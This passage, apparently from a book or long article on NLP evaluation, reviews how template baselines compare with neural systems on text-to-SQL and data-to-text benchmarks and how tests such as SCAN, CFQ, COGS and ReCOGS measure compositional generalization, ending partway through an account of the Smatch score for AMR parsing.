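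The last column is the strongest evidence against the benchmarks, because none of the neural systems scored higher than a perfect template-filler would have. A better sorting program with the same stored queries could therefore have matched every one of them. The scores don't show whether the neural systems themselves worked by sorting.

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues still see some value in the question split. People can express the same request in many ways, and recognizing it in each form is hard. Even perfect template-filling would have reached only 69 percent on ATIS, and the real system scored 46. A company that is confident its data cover everything its users will ever ask needs to know whether the system can handle new wordings, and the question split measures that.

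### Holding back whole queries

People who understand a question about the courses Professor Smith teaches and another about courses that meet on Fridays can also understand a question about Professor Smith's Friday courses. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues introduced the query split to test whether systems can do the same. They replace the names in all queries with variables, merge queries that become identical, and randomly assign each resulting query, with all its questions, to the training, development or test data. Every test question therefore requires a query that the system has never seen.

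The template system necessarily scored 0 percent on every query split. The neural systems did better, but only slightly on most datasets. Their best scores were 2 percent on Advising, 6 on Scholar, 11 on Restaurants, 32 on ATIS and 40 on GeoQuery. All but the most basic of the neural systems scored 100 percent on the question split of Restaurants.

A system's score on the question split can reveal little about how it will do on the query split. One of the five systems, a neural network that could also copy words from the question into the query, scored about 70 percent on the question splits of both Advising and GeoQuery. On the query splits, it scored 0 percent on Advising and 20 percent on GeoQuery.

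The researchers also looked at what this system wrote when it was wrong. On the query split of Advising, 675 of its 705 outputs matched the query for a different question in the dataset, except for the names. Although the system could write any query, it behaved almost exactly like a template-filler. On ATIS, it got 111 of 347 queries right, and another 162 were wrong but matched no other query in the dataset. Some of these had trivial faults such as an extra comma, while others combined parts of familiar queries in new ways. The same design apparently learned to reuse whole queries from Advising but to recombine parts of queries from ATIS.

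A low score on a query split is not clear evidence of misunderstanding, though. The training data contain only some of Advising's 211 distinct queries. A network that starts with no knowledge of SQL has to learn from those alone which parts of a query can be combined. It might identify what a student wants to know and still be unable to write the query.

Three smaller datasets provide better evidence that neural systems could do more than fill templates. Academic, IMDB and Yelp have fewer than 200 questions each and hardly repeat a query. On the question split, with variables in place of names, perfect template-filling would have scored 11 percent on Academic, 47 on IMDB and 25 on Yelp. The best neural systems scored 77, 52 and 44. A system can exceed the template limit only by writing queries that weren't in its training data, so these networks must have composed at least some of their answers.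 This is easy on Academic, though, because every question begins with "return me", names the kind of information wanted and then adds conditions in much the same order as the query.

To test whether repetition in the training data had taught the networks bad habits, the researchers kept only one question for each query in four of the datasets. Accuracy on the query split stayed the same or fell, which suggests that repetition was not the cause.

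The choice of notation turned out to be more important. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues also retrained an existing neural parser on the logical forms for ATIS and GeoQuery instead of SQL, and there the query split had only a limited effect. Logical forms stay closer to the wording of the question. "What state has the largest capital" and "which state's capital city is the largest" share one SQL query in the dataset, but they have two logical forms:

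`(A, (state(A), loc(B, A), largest(B, capital(B))))`

`(A, largest(B, (state(A), capital(A, B), city(B))))`

The researchers suggest that a notation which follows the structure of sentences encourages a model to learn how the parts combine. Their split may also be easier to pass in this notation. If the first of these formulas is in the training data and the second is in the test data, the split counts the second as new, even though the system has already learned to answer a question with the same meaning. Either way, a large drop on a query split is partly due to the notation and not entirely to a failure to understand English. Researchers have since designed splits that control more precisely which combinations are new.

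### A restaurant template written in three hours

Template systems have also competed directly with neural ones at generation. Puzikov and Gurevych's *E2E NLG Challenge* describes two systems they developed for a public challenge based on the E2E dataset. The neural network took about a month to develop and several more days to tune, while the template took about three hours.

They wrote the template after looking through the training data. Six of the eight attributes have fewer than seven possible values, and the other two are names of places, so there is little to put into words. Most of the human descriptions also mention the attributes in a similar order. Puzikov and Gurevych wrote a short text with slots in that order and cut it into pieces, each of which appears only if the entry contains the attribute. For a coffee shop called The Golden Palace, the pieces are:

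| Part of the entry | Part of the text |
|---|---|
| `name[The Golden Palace]`, `eatType[coffee shop]` | The Golden Palace is a coffee shop |
| `food[English]` | which serves English food |
| `priceRange[high]` | in the high price range. |
| `customerRating[average]` | It has an average customer rating |
| `area[riverside]` | and is located in the riverside area. |

A few rules handle the details. One changes "a" to "an" before "average". Another puts ratings such as "3 out of 5" after the word "rating", where they sound better. A third puts "family-friendly" before "coffee shop" if the place welcomes families, and adds a sentence at the end if it doesn't.

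For the same entry, their neural network produced, "The Golden Palace is a high priced coffee shop located in the city centre." This leaves out the food and the rating and puts the coffee shop in the wrong part of town. TGen, the organizers' neural baseline, included all six facts. Puzikov and Gurevych picked this entry to illustrate typical mistakes, so it is little evidence of how common they are. To measure that, they checked all three systems' outputs for 100 randomly chosen entries from the development data. The table gives the number of errors they found and each system's BLEU score on the full development data, on a scale from 0 to 1.

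| | Template | TGen | Their neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted content | 0 | 9 | 49 |
| Changed content | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Bad grammar | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Punctuation errors | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| BLEU | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The network with 49 omissions has the highest BLEU score, and the template with none has the lowest. This is probably because the people who wrote the reference texts also left things out, and the network learned to do the same. Puzikov and Gurevych trusted their own reading over the scores and entered the template in the challenge.

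The template's zeros for omissions and grammatical errors are less impressive than they look. It has a piece of text for every attribute, so it can hardly omit one. Its creators also judged the grammar themselves, by the same standards they had applied when writing it. Still, meeting those standards took remarkably little work.

*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) reports how 20 competing systems and TGen performed on the test data in the challenge itself, where crowd workers did the judging. The workers ranked the outputs of five systems at a time for the same entry. They ranked quality with the entry in front of them, considering grammar, fluency and adequacy. In a separate task, they ranked naturalness without seeing the entry, by asking themselves whether a native speaker could have written the text. The organizers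 then grouped the systems so that those within a group did not differ reliably.

The three-hour template came between second and fourth place for quality and between fifth and tenth for naturalness. In each ranking it was in the second-best group, and only one system was reliably better. It did worse on word-overlap scores. Its BLEU score was 0.57, against 0.66 for the best of the main entries, and it was 14th of 21 on the average of five such scores. Dušek and colleagues had already noted that systems with hand-written rules often do as well as neural ones in people's judgment while scoring lower on word overlap. In the full analysis, the correlations between these scores and the crowd workers' rankings were all below 0.2.

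The system ranked first for naturalness was a basic neural network with no way to check that it had included every fact. A reader who didn't have the data would have liked its short, fluent texts best, but they left out so much that the system shared last place for quality.

E2E is therefore a very easy test of putting facts into acceptable English. The rankings also didn't reflect the template's inability to vary its wording as people do. Workers compared texts for one entry at a time, so they had no reason to mind if a system described every restaurant in the same way. With restaurant names removed, the template's descriptions of all 630 test entries contain only 57 different words and punctuation marks, the fewest of any system. A set of human descriptions, one for each of the same entries, contains 542.

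Two other teams made their templates from human descriptions in the training data by replacing the values with slots. The resulting texts were more varied, and one of the two systems used 399 different words. But both systems came last for naturalness and were only in the third of five groups for quality. Crowd workers judged that one of the systems left out information in 29 percent of its texts, perhaps because the human descriptions it copied were incomplete. A poor result for one template system therefore doesn't mean that templates can't score well on a benchmark, since someone else may write better ones.

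Crowd workers can rank an accurate description below one that contradicts itself. In one published example, the entry is for a restaurant called The Cricketers that is not family-friendly. A worker ranked the template's accurate but wooden description last of five, below one that called the place "a family-friendly restaurant that is not family-friendly".

### Basketball summaries from fixed sentences

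RotoWire is harder for templates because a system has to choose which facts to report. An average game comes with 628 pieces of data, and the journalists' summaries are about 337 words long. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) tested several neural systems and a very simple template on the dataset. The template reports the result, gives the six highest scorers' statistics in fixed wording, and ends with a stock sentence.

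To compare the systems, Wiseman and colleagues trained another program to extract facts from the texts. If a summary said that the Miami Heat had scored 95 points, the program should extract the team, the number and the label "points". They could then check how many of the extracted facts agreed with the data, and how many also appeared in the journalist's summary of the same game. The extraction program was over 90 percent accurate on data it had not been trained on, but it found only about 60 percent of the facts it could have found.

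The neural systems produced fluent text and generally did well on word-overlap scores, but they were significantly worse than the template at choosing which facts to report and at reporting them correctly. This is a poor result, because the template encodes only one fact about basketball, that high scorers matter. The measure may favour the template a little, since facts are especially easy to extract from sentences like "James scored 30 points". Even so, a network that had learned to read the table should have beaten a list of top scorers fairly easily.

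On E2E, a template scored close to the best system, which suggests that the benchmark was too easy. On RotoWire, the template's output clearly does not read like a journalist's summary, but comparing it with the neural systems' output shows that those systems failed at the main part of the task, a failure that their fluent texts and respectable word-overlap scores had hidden.

The template could hardly avoid a low BLEU score, because BLEU compares its output with human summaries that include information missing from the tables. Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, found that only about 60 percent of the content of the human summaries can be traced to the tables. In a summary that Wiseman and colleagues reproduce, the journalist writes that Miami led only once, within the first five minutes, and that injuries were taking a toll on its overused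 starters, none of which is in the table. A system that has only the table can't match these sentences without making things up.

### Rules written by language models

A person needs three hours to write rules for restaurants, but WebNLG covers many subjects, from universities to astronauts, each with its own relations. Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, had language models write the rules. The resulting program turns RDF triples into text without using a language model or any other neural network.

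The models divide the work like a software team. One receives the predicates for a subject area, such as "academic staff size", with a sample triple for each, and writes test cases until each predicate has at least three. A second model designs the program as a list of functions, and a third writes the functions one by one. The program then runs on the test cases, while another model judges whether each text contains all the facts, adds nothing and reads well. After five failures the run stops, and a further model decides whether to rewrite particular functions or start again with a new design. This repeats until the program passes all the tests or reaches a limit of 10 rounds for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 25 for the other models. The models never receive the human-written descriptions in the dataset.

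The programs average 168 lines. A typical one groups the triples by subject, attaches some of them as modifiers and builds a clause from the rest. This makes the programs much more flexible than a collection of complete sentences. The new method covers WebNLG with 16 programs. An earlier method, which Lango and Dušek helped develop in 2024, had language models write a template for each combination of predicates and produced more than 113,000 templates for the same dataset.

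Lango and Dušek compared the programs with two neural systems. They fine-tuned BART, a fairly small pretrained model, on the human descriptions, and prompted Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters, without fine-tuning it. They tested the systems on WebNLG's standard test data, three further test sets with factual, counterfactual and fictional triples, and OpenDialKG, a collection of dialogues in which each utterance comes with the triples it expresses.

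The table shows results on the standard WebNLG test for the programs that GPT-4.1 wrote. The BLEU scores are for the whole test and for the part on subjects outside the training data. The other rows give the percentage of texts, for a random sample of 100 entries, in which six specialists found a fault.

| | Fine-tuned BART | Prompted Llama 3.3 | Programs by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, whole test | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
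| BLEU, other subject areas | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Unsupported facts | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| Minor inaccuracies, such as misspelt names | 22 | 7 | 0 |
| Omissions | 25 | 6 | 6 |
| Awkward or ungrammatical text | 20 | 22 | 19 |

BART has the highest BLEU score on the whole test and by far the most false statements, much like Puzikov and Gurevych's network on E2E. The contrast is even stronger on OpenDialKG, where BART has a BLEU score of 0.94 and the GPT-4.1 program 0.31. BART had evidently learned to reproduce the utterances almost word for word, yet an LLM judge, a language model that rates outputs, found omissions in 14 percent of its texts and only 2 percent of the program's.

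The programs wrote less natural English on the additional test sets. On the factual triples, the LLM judge accepted the grammar of 98 percent of Llama's texts and 73 percent of the GPT-4.1 programs' texts. This was partly because unexpected date formats made some programs fail. A person would hardly notice a different date format, but one would expect rules to be brittle in this way.

The judge's figures warrant caution because the judge, Llama 3.3, had also decided during development whether each program passed its tests. The programs had therefore already been selected for producing texts that Llama 3.3 would accept. The specialists' ratings don't have this problem, but they cover only 100 entries, and all six specialists worked at the researchers' own institution. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 are also well behind the models of late 2026. A current model would presumably make fewer mistakes when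 writing the text directly, and it would also write better programs.

Engineers can trace the programs' texts to the code that produced them. Lango and Dušek highlighted a word in each of 25 outputs and asked two software engineers to find the line of code responsible. The engineers found it every time, in ten seconds on average. They also repaired every omission that the specialists had found, usually within five minutes.

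But the programs work only because their author supplied the knowledge of what the triples meant, such as that a birthplace calls for "was born in" and that a staff size is a number of people. Weaker models wrote worse programs, and those by Llama 3.3 had a BLEU score of 0.29. Puzikov and Gurevych supplied this kind of knowledge for the restaurant template, and the annotators who had written the queries supplied it for the text-to-SQL templates. A strong template baseline shows that a system can do well on a benchmark without understanding anything when it produces its output, but not that the task could have been solved without anyone or anything ever having understood the data.

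### Templates that combine

Van Deemter, Krahmer and Theune argue in *Real vs. template-based natural language generation* that templates need not be as shallow as those described so far, because nothing prevents a template system from using linguistic rules. They wrote long before neural generators, when the rival approach was to build sentences step by step from such rules, and researchers often regarded templates as a crude substitute.

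Their main example is GoalGetter, which writes reports of football matches in Dutch. Its data might include a penalty scored by Kluivert of Ajax in the 38th minute. The template for goals has the verb "scored" and three slots, for the player, the goal and the time, but the system doesn't simply copy values from the data into them. For the player, it generates a set of expressions such as "Kluivert", "the striker" and "he". It tries the possible combinations, discards any that break grammatical rules about pronouns or don't fit what the report has already mentioned, and picks one of the rest at random. Each template also has conditions. This one applies only if the report has already given the result of the match, the goal is the next one to describe and it isn't an own goal.

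Such a system has to keep track of what the reader already knows, which many neural generators of the 2010s did not do reliably. Van Deemter and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp line between template systems and others. But they accept that the larger the fixed part of a template, the more templates a system needs and the less its templates reflect how language is put together. Their own earlier system used long templates, while most of GoalGetter's contain little more than a verb and its slots.

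At that size, filling templates is hard to distinguish from composing sentences. Zettlemoyer and Collins's parser had an entry for "borders" with two open places, one for each state, which could also be called a template. At the other extreme, each template in Finegan-Dollak and colleagues' system is an entire query, and no two can combine. GoalGetter is too different from that system to be used in its defense, or to be dismissed because that system scored zero on new queries.

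When a neural network scores no better than a template baseline, saying that it may only be filling templates is too vague to be much of a criticism unless the critic also says how large the templates are. The copying network reused entire queries on Advising but combined smaller parts in new ways on ATIS, and readers could not have seen this difference from its scores on the question splits.

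## Tests with unfamiliar sentence structures

A query split guarantees that every test query is new, but it does not guarantee that the query's parts appeared in training. A parser that fails may be unable to combine what it knows, or it may never have learned one of the parts. Researchers have therefore built tests meant to measure compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar words and structures. In these tests, every word and construction occurs in the training data, but some combinations do not.

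### One missing verb

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, an artificial language of movement commands. It has 13 words, from which a set of rules generates 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. "Walk twice" becomes `WALK WALK`, "walk left" becomes `LTURN WALK`, and "walk around left" becomes `LTURN WALK` four times. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the usual choice for machine translation. The networks started with no knowledge of English.

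When the test commands were a random fifth of the dataset, the best network got 99.8 percent of them right. Lake and Baroni then held out almost everything involving "jump". The training data contained the one-word command "jump" with its action, and all the commands for walking, running and looking. One of the test commands was "jump around left after jump twice", which a person could work out as follows:

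1. "Walk twice" is `WALK WALK`, so "jump twice" is `JUMP JUMP`.
2. "Walk around left" is `LTURN WALK` four times, so "jump around left" is `LTURN JUMP` four times.
3. "After" puts the second part first, so the answer is `JUMP JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP`.

The best network got 1.2 percent of these commands right.

Accuracy was much higher, at 90.3 percent, when the same experiment used "turn left" in place of "jump". The likely reason is that the action `LTURN` also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the training data showed how it combines with other actions, while `JUMP` occurred only on its own. Inside one of the networks, the representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", but "jump" wasn't close to anything. Lake and Baroni suspect that people would have no trouble with the task, but they concede that the training data may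 not show a network that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. They therefore added some longer "jump" commands to the training data. The best network reached 38.3 percent with eight of these commands and 88.4 percent with 32. The networks could learn the pattern, but they needed far more examples than someone who understood the rule would.

A network could score well and still behave oddly. One answered "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but got the shorter "jump right and turn left" wrong.

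In another test, networks trained on commands that required at most 22 actions were tested on commands that required 24 to 48. The best network scored 20.8 percent. When the researchers prevented it from ending its answer before the correct length, it scored 60.2 percent, so much of the failure came from stopping too early.

Several researchers questioned how much SCAN shows. The follow-up study *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested networks on held-out combinations of words they had seen in many commands, such as "jump", "around" and "right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), this produced considerably more evidence of systematic generalization, though the researchers still concluded that the networks had not learned the rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalization. It proposes reversing the task so that the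 model has to recover the command from the actions, which some models that do well on SCAN cannot do.

### Measuring how new a combination is

SCAN's designers chose by hand what to hold out of the training data. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) instead calculate how much the combinations in the test data differ from those in the training data. They call the basic elements "atoms" and the combinations "compounds". If the training data contain "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then "Who produced Inception?" has only familiar atoms but combines "who" with "produced" for the first time.

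For a training set V and a test set W, they define compound divergence as:

`D(V, W) = 1 − Σ pₖ^0.1 · qₖ^0.9`

Here pₖ is compound k's share of the compounds in the training data, and qₖ is its share in the test data. The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no compound in common. Because the exponent on pₖ is small, whether a compound occurs in training matters much more than how often it occurs. A compound that makes up half of the test distribution adds 0.5 to the sum if it is equally common in training, about 0.34 if its share in training is one percent, and nothing if it is absent from training. For atoms, both exponents are 0.5, which penalizes any difference in frequency.

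Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ) is the dataset built on this idea. A program used a set of rules to generate 239,357 questions and the corresponding SPARQL queries for Freebase, a large database of general facts. One question is "Which costume designer of [E.T.] married [Mannequin]'s cinematographer?" Because each question comes with a record of the rules that produced it, the researchers could treat the rules as atoms and count their combinations exactly. They then searched for splits that kept atom divergence at 0.02 and made compound divergence as high as possible, about 0.7.

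A query split of CFQ, made for comparison, had a compound divergence of only 0.008. A query can be new as a whole even when all its smaller combinations are common in the training data, so two tests on "unseen queries" may differ greatly in difficulty.

The three types of network that Keysers and colleagues tested got more than 95 percent of the questions right on a random split, but averaged below 20 percent on the high-divergence splits. Between these extremes, accuracy fell quite regularly as compound divergence rose. *-CFQ* (2020) reports the same relationship for networks designed specifically for compositional generalization.

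Kim and Linzen (2020) point out in *COGS* that a split with high compound divergence need not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. A low score shows that a parser handled many unusual combinations badly, but not which part of English grammar it failed to learn.

### Hedgehogs and cakes on plates

Kim and Linzen's own dataset, COGS, holds out specific grammatical combinations. A program generated simple English sentences and their logical forms. The sentence "A cat smiled" has this one:

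`cat(x_1) AND smile.agent(x_2, x_1)`

It means that there is a cat and an event of smiling, and that the cat does the smiling. The numbers are the words' positions in the sentence, counting from zero.

There are 24,155 training examples and 21 kinds of new combination, with 1,000 test sentences for each. Most of them put a familiar word into a familiar structure where it has not occurred before. In training, for instance, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake". A test sentence is "The baby liked the hedgehog". Other cases involve verbs, so that a parser may have to interpret "A muffin was blessed" after encountering "blessed" only in active sentences. In the remaining three cases the structure itself is new:

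| In training | In the test |
|---|---|
| Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the plate burned. |
| Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced. | Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced. |
| Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table. | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor. |

Kim and Linzen trained two kinds of recurrent network and a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The networks scored between 96 and 99 percent on new sentences of familiar kinds, but averaged between 16 and 35 percent on the 21 new combinations. Results varied a great deal between runs that differed only in their random starting values. Giving the transformer five times as many parameters did not help. Training on a hundred examples of each restricted word instead of one improved the scores, but only in the cases that concerned words rather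 than sentence structure.

All the networks scored zero or nearly zero on the three cases with new structures. The deepest test sentences have twelve levels of nesting, which few people could follow. But people do understand three to five levels, and the networks failed on those too. In about 90 percent of their errors on nested sentences, the networks ended the logical form too early.

*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the cases about words as learning to fill fixed templates. This description is fair, because a parser with a template for "The baby liked the ___" only has to insert "hedgehog". Since 18 of the 21 cases are of this kind, a parser can score 86 percent on COGS without getting any new structure right. Later parsers came close to this. In a comparison of published results, one specialized system scored 82 percent overall, with 96 percent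 on the cases about words and no more than 1 percent on any of the three cases about structure.

### Real questions and unfamiliar databases

Such failures occur with questions that people wrote as well as with artificial data. In *Improving Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, Oren, Herzig and colleagues (2020) made new query splits of ATIS, GeoQuery, Advising and Scholar. A standard neural parser averaged 74.9 percent exact match on the question splits and 10.8 percent on the query splits. On Advising, its score fell from 90.0 percent to 0.1 percent.

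One remedy trained the network to look at the word "largest" when writing the part of the query that means "largest". Another kept a record of which words the network had already used, so that it would not overlook new information in a question. The best combination of remedies raised the average on the query splits to 25.4 percent. Three quarters of the original parser's wrong outputs repeated a query pattern from the training data. The remedies made such repetition less common, but new patterns were not necessarily correct. A parser restricted to grammatically valid SQL produced new patterns in most of its errors and was hardly more accurate.

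Herzig and Berant (2020), in *Span-based Semantic Parsing for Compositional Generalization*, split GeoQuery in two ways, using its notation without variables. Their template split follows the same principle as the query split. Their length split uses the 280 longest queries for testing and the other 600 for training and development. The length split is harder because a parser that has seen only short queries must combine the pieces into longer ones.

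Spider's database split holds out whole databases, but a test query may still follow a pattern seen in training. "How many singers are there?" and "How many airports are there?" need the same simple query with a different table. When Spider appeared in 2018, the best system tested in the Spider paper got an exact match on only about 12 percent of the questions under this split. We can't tell from this low score whether the system failed to combine phrases or failed to connect the question's words with the names of columns. Later high scores are just as ambiguous, because a system could earn them by reusing query patterns on new tables.

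### Parsers that build queries from phrases

Herzig and Berant's parser works more like the older grammar-based systems than like the networks that write a query from left to right. A neural network classifies each stretch of words in the question as naming something in the database, combining two smaller stretches, or contributing nothing. In "New York borders", the first two words give `stateid('new york')` and the last gives `next_to_1`. These must combine as `next_to_1(stateid('new york'))`, because `next_to_1` takes a state as its argument. The parser then searches for the best way to combine all the phrases into a whole query.

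In *On graph-based reentrancy-free semantic parsing*, Petit and Corro (2023) drop the requirement that related words stand next to each other. For example, "most" in "the state with the most people" separates ideas that the query may need to combine in a different order. Their parser attaches predicates and names to individual words, then looks for the best set of links between them.

The table shows the percentage of GeoQuery questions for which each parser's query returned the right answer.

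| Parser | Standard split | Template split | Length split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network writing left to right | 78.5 | 46.0 | 24.3 |
| Fine-tuned BART | 87.1 | 67.0 | 19.3 |
| Herzig and Berant, without the hand-made word list | 78.9 | 65.9 | 41.4 |
| Herzig and Berant, full system | 86.1 | 82.2 | 63.6 |
| Petit and Corro | 92.9 | 89.9 | 74.9 |

Pretraining helped BART with new templates but not with longer queries. The structured parsers nearly closed the gap on the template split. They did not close it on the length split, but they did far better there than the other systems. Petit and Corro found that the script everyone had used to run GeoQuery's queries contained errors that inflated the scores, but correcting the errors changed their own results by about one point at most.

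Some of the structured parsers' success comes from knowledge people supplied. Herzig and Berant gave their parser a list of words for the items in the database, with at most two hand-written phrases for each, such as "border" and "borders" for `next_to_1`. Without these phrases, the parser scored no better than BART on the template split. With only 540 training examples, it apparently couldn't learn enough vocabulary to benefit fully from its way of combining phrases. But it was still more than twice as accurate as BART on longer queries.

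*Compositional Generalisation with Structured Reordering and Fertility Layers* (Lindemann, Koller and Titov, 2022) uses a looser kind of structure. Its network first predicts how many symbols of the query each word should produce, then puts those symbols in order. Trained on ATIS queries with fewer than four conditions and tested on queries with more than four, it scored 35.4 percent, compared with 19.0 for BART. On the ordinary split, however, it scored 74.2 percent and BART scored 87.0. Structure that helps with unfamiliar combinations can make a parser worse at familiar questions, perhaps because real users don't always phrase things in a way that lines up with the query.

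These parsers show that the training data contain enough information to interpret most of the new combinations if a system is built to combine meanings phrase by phrase, so the tests are fair in that respect. The left-to-right networks were not built that way and mostly did not learn to do it.

### When the notation causes the failure

On COGS, parsers with built-in structure also handled the cases that ordinary networks got almost entirely wrong. But Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, showed that some of the networks' failures had little to do with meaning. They rewrote the logical forms without changing their meaning and trained the same kinds of network on the new versions.

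Their simplest change was to delete the `x_` before each number, so that `cat(x_1)` became `cat(1)`. On test sentences whose object was a name that had appeared in training only in isolation, the transformer's accuracy rose from 62.4 to 81.1 percent. The deleted characters carried no information, but because of them, a comma in the training data was followed by `x` about ten times as often as by "Emma", the most frequent name. A network trained on this data would tend to write `x` where a name belonged.

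The numbers caused a more serious problem. They give the positions of words, so long sentences need high numbers, and the deeply nested test sentences need numbers that never occur in training, which the network therefore cannot learn to use. Wu and colleagues joined existing training sentences end to end, which produced high numbers and long inputs but no deeper nesting. With enough of these examples, both the transformer and the recurrent network handled deeper nesting better than any published system in their comparison. Length and unfamiliar symbols therefore mostly explain the original scores near zero, which had looked like a failure to understand sentences inside sentences.

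The case is less clear for "The cake on the plate burned". In training, phrases such as "on the plate" occur only with objects, and therefore only with fairly high numbers. Wu and colleagues moved some objects to the front of their sentences to break this link, and the transformer's accuracy rose from 0 to 18.6 percent. It reached 82.7 percent when they added phrases like the one in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" and marked them in the same way as "on the plate". It is hard to attribute that last gain to the notation alone, because the added sentences also give the network examples of subjects with modifiers. Wu and colleagues note that a reasonable learner might conclude from the original data that only objects can have modifiers, since languages often treat subjects and objects differently.

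Their revised benchmark, ReCOGS, replaces the position numbers with random ones and accepts any consistent renumbering as correct. The networks now get some sentences right in every category, but the test is still hard. On subjects with modifiers, the recurrent network averaged 13.4 percent and the transformer 4.5 percent. Random numbering lowered scores compared with a version of ReCOGS that kept the position numbers, so the old numbering had made some parts of the task easier and others nearly impossible.

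A notation can inflate scores as well. Other researchers had translated COGS into a form without variables, on which models did much better. In that form, "A zebra needs to walk" becomes:

`need(agent = zebra, xcomp = walk(agent = zebra))`

The formula doesn't link the two zebras, so it would also be true if one zebra needed another zebra to walk. A parser that produces it has skipped the difficult part of the sentence, which is working out that the same zebra does the needing and the walking.

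### Words that are not really new

These tests work only if the experimenter controls what the model has seen, and with a pretrained model the experimenter doesn't. A model pretrained on a large part of the web has seen "hedgehog" as an object many times, even if the COGS training set leaves out such sentences.

In 2022, Kim, Linzen and Smolensky tested T5, a pretrained model from Google, on COGS with the restricted words replaced. They used either made-up strings of letters or entirely new symbols for which the model had no learned representation. T5's accuracy on the new combinations fell in both conditions, and further with the new symbols, so part of its earlier success had come from already knowing the words. But new symbols are a severe test, because the model has to learn how to represent them from very few examples. A person who reads "The baby liked the wug" has past experience of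 reading unfamiliar words to rely on.

In 2023, Bingzhi Li and colleagues introduced SLOG, a dataset that addresses the other weakness of COGS, its emphasis on words. It adds 17 cases with new structures, including questions and relative clauses in positions where they never appear in training. The best transformer, pretrained or not, reached 40.6 percent accuracy. A parser with built-in grammatical structure reached 70.8 percent, so even the kind of system that had nearly solved COGS had trouble with a wider range of structures.

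### Prompted language models

Prompting improved results on the older tests within a few years. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave an OpenAI code model 14 examples that showed how to break a SCAN command into shorter commands and translate them in order. The model translated at least 99 percent of commands correctly on every split, including the length split. When the examples showed the reasoning without first breaking the command down, accuracy on the length split was 16 percent. Later that year, Andrew Drozdov and colleagues extended the method to CFQ and averaged 95 percent accuracy on the splits with high compound divergence.

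The claim that neural networks cannot pass these tests is therefore out of date. But people designed the prompts, which demonstrated the strategy that SCAN was supposed to test for. The experiments show that a language model can apply a decomposition method to new cases once someone has shown it how. They are weaker evidence that it would have found the method by itself.

In *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, Somov and Tutubalina (2025) compared text-to-SQL models on three splits of a corrected version of Spider. They fine-tuned T5 and Llama 3, and prompted GPT-4 with relevant examples from the training data. The table gives execution accuracy in percent.

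| Model | New databases | New query templates | Longer queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 3 billion parameters | 70.9 | 73.8 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 73.1 | 69.7 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 76.5 | 86.0 | 66.4 |

The databases in the last two columns also occur in training. New templates no longer cause a collapse like the one Finegan-Dollak and colleagues found, and GPT-4 did better on them than on new databases. Longer queries were still the hardest for every model. GPT-4's lead is hard to interpret because it is much larger than the other two models and saw a lot of SQL in pretraining, so few of these templates could have been new to it.

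GPT-4 and Llama 3 are several generations old, so the last column shouldn't be taken as a limit on what language models can do at the end of 2026. Splitting the benchmark's own data also does little to test a current model, because the model has already learned most of the combinations elsewhere. A serious test would need words and structures that are absent from the web, which would almost require a new artificial language.

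### How far artificial languages stand in for English

In an artificial language with 13 words and known rules, an experimenter can be sure that the training data leaves out "jump twice" but includes everything needed to understand it. This is an advantage over collections of real questions, where an experimenter can't be sure of both.

Networks that did very well on familiar combinations in SCAN and CFQ did badly on unfamiliar ones, and Oren and colleagues found the same drop on questions about flights and university courses. COGS is closer to English than SCAN is, because its grammar covers sentence types that make up 70 to 80 percent of the sentences in several collections of real English.

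The remedies carried over less well to real questions. Herzig and Berant's parser scored 100 percent on two difficult SCAN splits, where each word has one fixed contribution. Herzig and Berant acknowledge that real questions are often less regular. "What is the minimum, and maximum age of all singers from France?" mentions age once, but the SQL query needs it twice. The query also needs a `country` column, which the question never mentions. A parser that expects every item in the query to have its own phrase can't handle this properly. Success on SCAN is thus partly due to its regularity.

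Artificial data also remove most of what makes English hard. CFQ avoids ambiguity by design, and each sentence in COGS has only one reading. In real conversation, people use context and general knowledge to decide what a sentence means, perhaps even when its grammar is unfamiliar. Failure on an artificial language is therefore better evidence of how a network learns rules from limited data than of how well a pretrained model understands English. Success is even weaker evidence about English, since the model has faced none of these difficulties.

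### Parsing ordinary text

For parsers that turn ordinary sentences into AMR graphs, the usual score is Smatch, which Shu Cai and Kevin Knight introduced in 2013. It breaks each graph into small statements. For "The boy wants to go", there are six:

| Things and events | Relations |
|---|---|
| w is a wanting | the one who wants in w is b |
| b is a boy | the thing wanted in w is g |
| g is a going | the one who goes in g is b |

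The letters are arbitrary, so the program looks for the way of matching the letters in the parser's graph to those in the correct graph that makes the most statements agree. There are too many possibilities to try them all for a long sentence, and the program normally starts from several initial guesses and improves them step by step. Precision P is the share of the parser's statements that match, and recall R is the share of the correct statements that the parser found. The score combines them:

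`F = 2PR / (P + R)`

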